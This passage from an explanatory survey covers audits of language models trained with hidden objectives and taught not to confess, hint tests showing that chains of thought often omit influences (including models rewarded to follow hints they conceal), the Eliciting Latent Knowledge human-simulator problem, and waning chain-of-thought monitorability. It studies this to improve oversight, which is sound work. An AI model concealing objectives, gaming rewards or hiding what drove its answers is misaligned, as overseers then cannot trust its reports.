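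Rediscovering the shared-words rule is weaker evidence than finding an unknown shortcut, because researchers have written about that rule for years and the language model's training data may have included it. The method also can't find a shortcut that can't be written as a true-or-false expression, such as a vague matter of style. When an example contained several patterns, the program usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct answer.

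### A language model with a hidden objective

Language models allow a harder test, because researchers can train them to conceal the planted behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in a 2025 "auditing game". *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that they trained a language model with an exploitable reward model, a program that scores answers but has flaws that let some answers earn undeserved points. The language model's hidden objective was to exploit such flaws, and further training taught it not to reveal that objective.

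Teams who hadn't been told the objective then searched for it with interpretability and prompting tools, according to *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. It contrasts this with another game from 2025, in which access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough for teams to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

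Four teams and one hidden objective are too few to establish how well any tool works, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

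The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Force the openings of many replies | 51.6% |
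| Push the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. A second AI model wrote varied prompts for them, and without this help they did no better than ordinary chat. Pushing the activations toward honesty made results worse. The models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

Tools that read activations helped in some cases. One version of the model was skeptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which found features for regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.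 A more capable agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

### Comparing neurons before and after training

Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviors by comparing each neuron in an altered open model with the same neuron in the original. An auditor can then examine the neurons that differ and use descriptions of what activates them and what they add to the output to infer what the new behavior might be. Unlike a sparse autoencoder or a probe, this method requires no additional training or labeled examples.

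Shone and Dunlap applied the method to models with backdoors and to two less direct kinds of alteration. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They found neurons behind the trained behaviors and report that neurons helped an auditor discover what the training had hidden. The fine-tuning reused functions neurons already had, which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

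They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models did worse on cybersecurity questions, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A test based only on the models' answers could have missed this.

### From planted behaviors to accidental ones

Some tools may detect traces of the training used to plant a behavior more easily than the behavior itself. In AuditBench, having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained on invented documents, probably because they had learned to write similar documents. It succeeded in 87% of attempts on those models when they had the weaker concealment training. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked to write messages as a user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, reproducing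 its training conversations. A shortcut that a model picks up from ordinary data may leave no such trace.

Results were much worse for models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment method. The tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, so even these models may be easier to audit than ones whose unwanted behavior developed more diffusely.

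Shone and Dunlap's comparison also requires a version of the model from before the behavior appeared. Auditors usually have one when somebody has fine-tuned an open model. But if a model learned a shortcut during its original training, as BERT did from MNLI, the earlier version may be too different or too undeveloped for a useful comparison.

In other ways, accidental shortcuts may be easier to find than planted ones. Nobody trained the horse classifier to conceal its use of the tag, and a simple edit was enough to confirm that it used the tag. The airplane padding and the patterns that UNMASK found in MNLI were also accidental, so inspection tools can find such shortcuts.

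Researchers have also used the same tool on both kinds of case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed that the model sometimes internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods, which is good evidence that the findings were real. They couldn't calculate how many the tool had missed, because they had no complete list of the model's behaviors.

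Lindsey describes a more limited use of inspection tools, in which investigators already know which unwanted behavior to explain, such as an attempt to cover up forbidden actions. Teams in an auditing game have to discover the behavior first.

Audits are hardest to interpret when they find nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and an audit would detect 58% of such behaviors without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, that probability falls to about 30%. With a detection rate of 22%, it falls only to 44%. These figures assume that detection rates for planted behaviors also apply to accidental ones. AuditBench also can't be used to measure the false alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behavior and the agent always makes ten guesses.

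## Hints that change an answer and go unmentioned

Asking a language model what it relied on takes seconds instead of the hours needed to study a circuit, and anyone can read the reply. But the reply may be wrong. For example, Claude described adding 36 and 59 by the school method of carrying, although researchers had traced a different method in its activations.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the answer and *plausible* if it convinces a reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that either can occur without the other. A model that misdiagnoses a patient might accurately describe its faulty reasoning, or it might defend the diagnosis with a convincing argument that had no role in producing it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds a third criterion, utility,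 or whether an explanation helps people achieve what they want. Readers can judge whether an explanation is convincing, but they can't tell whether it is faithful without knowing what produced the answer.

### Counting switches and mentions

Researchers usually solve this problem by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

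Suppose researchers do this with 100 four-option questions and always hint at an option the model didn't choose the first time. With the hint, 40 answers switch to the hinted option, and the explanations for 10 of those 40 answers mention the hint. The raw score is 10/40, or 25%.

Some of the 40 answers would have switched anyway, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. We can estimate how many from the switches to unhinted options. Suppose 16 answers switched to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is 8 per option, so chance should also have moved about 8 answers to the hinted option. The hint then accounts for 32 of the 40 switches, and the corrected score is 10/32, or 31%.

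In general, let $p$ be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, $q$ the share that switch to any other option, and $n$ the number of options. Researchers divide the raw score by

$$1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p} = 1 - \frac{0.16}{2 \times 0.40} = 0.8.$$

This assumes that random switches are equally likely to go to any option, and that all 10 mentions came from answers that changed because of the hint.

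The 60 answers that did not switch to the hint also matter, because a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it changed the answer, would get a perfect score on this test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an added phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In the example, the raw score is 25% however many of the other 60 explanations mention the hint, but the correlation varies. It is 0.41 if none of them do, and zero if 15 do, because the model then mentions the hint 25% of the time whether or not it changed the answer.

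### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

The best-known early experiment is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of difficult reasoning question. The models wrote out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

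One question asked whether a sentence about the soccer player Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and correctly answered "plausible". When the worked examples all had the answer A, and A stood for "implausible", it instead answered "implausible" and wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably came from American football or golf.

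Reinforcement learning led later models to write much longer chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested two such models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message implying that somebody had obtained the answer without authorization. They also introduced the correction for chance described above. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For the unauthorized answers, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

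Claude's unfaithful chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 for its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

The researchers then tested whether more reinforcement learning would make models more faithful. Rewarding an earlier version of Claude only for correct answers raised its faithfulness scores at first, but they levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the experiment's six versions they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

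These hints were easy to use, since a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with clues that required some calculation. When a clue was complex enough that the models had to reason in writing to use it, the text almost always showed that they had used it. A chain of thought may therefore record difficult steps well but often miss influences that are easy to use, which usually include shortcuts such as trigger words.

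### Written steps that no longer affect the answer

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers to find out how a model's written steps become disconnected from its answer. The task was arithmetic modulo 97. For 2 × 9 − 19, the model had to write the intermediate step 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96.

To test whether a trained model used its written step, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number. If the new number is 50, a model that works step by step should answer 50 − 19 = 31. A model that ignores the written step calculates the answer directly from the original problem, so it still answers 96.

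When all the training examples were correct, the models used the step. The researchers then replaced the intermediate number with a random one in some examples, leaving the final answer correct. A little of this noise made hardly any difference. Above a threshold that depended on how often the original problems also contained errors, the models began to ignore the step. This makes sense because the original problem had become a better guide to the answer than the step.

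With perfect training data, both methods would have given the right answer every time, so accuracy can't explain why the models used the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. Working from the written step takes one subtraction, while skipping it also takes a multiplication. Making the original problem longer, and therefore harder to solve in one go, also made the models more faithful. Simplicity bias had led image networks to rely on a digit and ignore a vehicle, but here it favored the intended method.

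Large language models also learn from text that contains correct answers with careless working, so something similar could happen to them. This is only an analogy, since these transformers had three layers and were trained only on arithmetic.

### Predicting how a model will answer a related question

Hint tests are designed to find failures, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this makes them less useful as models improve. If a better model follows only 2 hints out of 100, researchers have just those two explanations to check. The paper proposes testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

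For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, reads the description and the prediction, then guesses how the first model will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation mentions the patient's age and age did affect the prediction, the predictor should guess better with the explanation when the second patient differs in age.

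Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, it has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

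They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and most came from real datasets, so they were more likely to be plausible than cases edited by a program. Explanations helped the five predictors guess for every model, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

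A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler interpretation is that a model's general beliefs affect both its answers and its explanations. A model that has learned to associate cholesterol with heart disease is likely to use cholesterol in its predictions and mention it in its explanations, even if it can't observe its own reasoning.

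For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, explaining that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, killing the men again. Overall, such failures did not seem to come mainly from hiding social bias. When the task was to predict someone's income, the failures were about 1.4 times as common if the two cases differed in education, but no more common if the cases differed in sex, race or age.

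These results are compatible with the poor results on hint tests, because an explanation can describe most of what a model uses and still leave out a suggestion from the user. The prediction test also doesn't require an explanation to describe the model's internal steps. Claude's account of carrying would score well, because anyone who followed it could predict Claude's answers to other sums. That may be enough for predicting what the model will do in similar cases, but it is not enough for predicting how the model will behave when conditions change, because two methods that agree on similar cases may then give different answers.

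### Self-reports that depend on a tool's description

Models also comment on their own state, for example by writing that they are stuck or making progress. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such comments depend on the model's situation or on the wording around it. Four models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a different reason. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats the ratings purely as output and doesn't claim that the models felt anything.

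The models could also use a tool that was described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state, but that had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status had less effect, and the ratings didn't change for Claude Opus 4.5 and fell by 0.08 for GPT-5.1. The soothing description was enough to produce the drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. In two of the four models, an instruction to ignore such language didn't remove the effect.

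The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used the soothing one when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. But this wouldn't easily explain why the description mattered so much. Szeider also accepts that the wording may have changed some internal state, which the ratings then reflected accurately. In either case, a developer couldn't use the ratings to tell whether the model was making progress.

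### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Language models can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence. Small changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma or asking for an explanation, can also change the answer. If an answer changes when a hint is added, the cause might therefore be the extra text rather than what the hint says.

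Researchers also commonly test an explanation by deleting the words it cites as important and checking whether the answer changes. But a model may use general knowledge to fill in what was deleted. Some models still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. Heavily edited text can also look unnatural and cause the model to refuse, or contain accidental patterns that the model responds to.

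These objections make the exact percentages doubtful but don't account for the main finding. Random variation should spread wrong answers over all the options, whereas the hints moved them toward one. Chen and colleagues' correction accounts for this variation on average but can't show which individual answers the hint changed. Adding an irrelevant remark of the same length would help check whether the extra text matters. Mayne and colleagues avoid some of the problems with edited text by using real cases.

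Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations could be faithful, because a model produces them by the same process as any other text and has no separate record of how it reached its answer. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This would work well for claims the doctor can check, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had favored a diagnosis because of a single word in the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

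### Training for faithful explanations

If a model's explanations are unfaithful because training never rewarded faithfulness, rewarding it might help. Cheah and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the person's apparent motive from helping to taking credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

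The correlation between a cue's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. It reached 0.691 on a type of question kept out of training. The improvement carried over less well to another kind of cue. After training on random insertions, Llama did somewhat better at mentioning a user's opinion, but Qwen did not. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model mention random insertions.

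In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but still failed to mention the same insertions when asked to explain their answers. So a model can have the information needed for a faithful explanation and leave it out.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a different method in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. In "I hate waking up early", it might be "hate". To test the result, they hid the word the model named and checked whether its answer changed. On a task about the sentiment of short messages, the answer of the larger of two older models changed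 in 14.0% of cases before training and 25.5% afterward.

The second figure is low partly because hiding one word often isn't enough to change an answer. Even the explanations Doi and colleagues constructed for training passed this test only 30.4% of the time. They also trained models to name the important word and to rewrite a sentence so that the model's own answer reversed, and training on either skill improved the other. For one of the three styles of explanation they tested, the gain also carried over to new tasks. In a few combinations of model, task and style, training made the explanations less faithful.

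Both studies suggest that training can make explanations more faithful for cues like those in the training data. But Cheah and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a model to mention a different kind of cue, such as a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### A reporter that learns what people would believe

These two methods take their training signal from the model's own behavior. Developers could instead reward a model for answers that people have checked, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) argued that this might teach it to give the answers people would believe.

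They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what will happen after each action it could take, including what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor may represent facts that the camera doesn't show. For example, it may represent that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.
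2. People can train the reporter only on cases in which they can work out the answer themselves.
3. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. An honest one translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other, a *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.
4. Since the training data can't separate the two, the outcome depends on something else, such as which one is simpler or easier to learn. This could be the human simulator.

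If all four are true, the reporter may be wrong in exactly the cases where people can't see the truth for themselves.

| What happens | Camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The problem has the same form as the stars and moons example. The honest reporter uses the intended feature and the human simulator uses a shortcut, but both give the same answers in the first two rows. The problem gets worse when the people who check the answers make mistakes. If they believe the picture in the third row and mark "yes" as correct, only the honest reporter loses points.

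One objection to the fourth premise is that an honest reporter should be simpler than a human simulator. The predictor already represents the diamond's location, so an honest reporter only has to read it off, while a human simulator also has to model a person. Christiano and colleagues reply that translation could be difficult because an advanced predictor might describe the world in terms that don't correspond neatly to "diamond" or "vault". A predictor that also has to predict how people behave may already contain much of what a human simulator needs.

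People could also check harder cases by staging thefts and installing extra sensors, so that the third row becomes part of the training data. The reporter might then learn to predict what someone with those sensors would believe, and fail when a thief fools the sensors too. Better checks would still reduce the number of ways it could fail, so they may be worth adding even if they can't fully solve the problem.

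The argument also shows only that the failure is possible. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, and rejected a training method if they could describe a plausible way for it to go wrong. Some experimental evidence is more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could usually still read the correct answer from the models' middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between prompts with truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the researchers knew all the correct answers, so they did not test the hardest version of the problem, which concerns facts that nobody can check.

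### Detecting an injected concept

A model can report on its internal states only if those states can affect its report in the right way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey tested whether they do by placing a known concept in a model's activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, he compared the model's activations on a prompt in capitals with those on the same prompt in ordinary type. He then added this pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

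In one successful trial, the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. For a trial to count as a success, the model had to report something unusual before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the injection at the best strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

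In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it more often said the word was intended and sometimes gave a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the visible text, but the reasons it gave were false.

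These results are evidence that models have some access to their internal processes, but they are far from showing that a model can explain its answers. Even the best model missed about four in five injections, and detecting one strong, artificial pattern is probably easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences determined an answer. The more capable models generally did better, so models released since then may be more reliable.

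### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may have to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem. This is some reason to trust a chain of thought. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps and a model can do only four at a time without writing anything. It has to write at least two intermediate results, and anyone who reads them can see part of how it reached the answer. A model that can do all 12 steps internally may still produce a chain of thought, but the answer need not depend on what it writes, as with the small transformers that skipped their written step.

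The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

In a statement the next day about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey gave two examples: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's encouraging result applied to clues that models could use only by reasoning in writing. As models need to write less, fewer hints and shortcuts will require written reasoning, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention one will be weaker evidence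 that the model didn't use it. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations directly.
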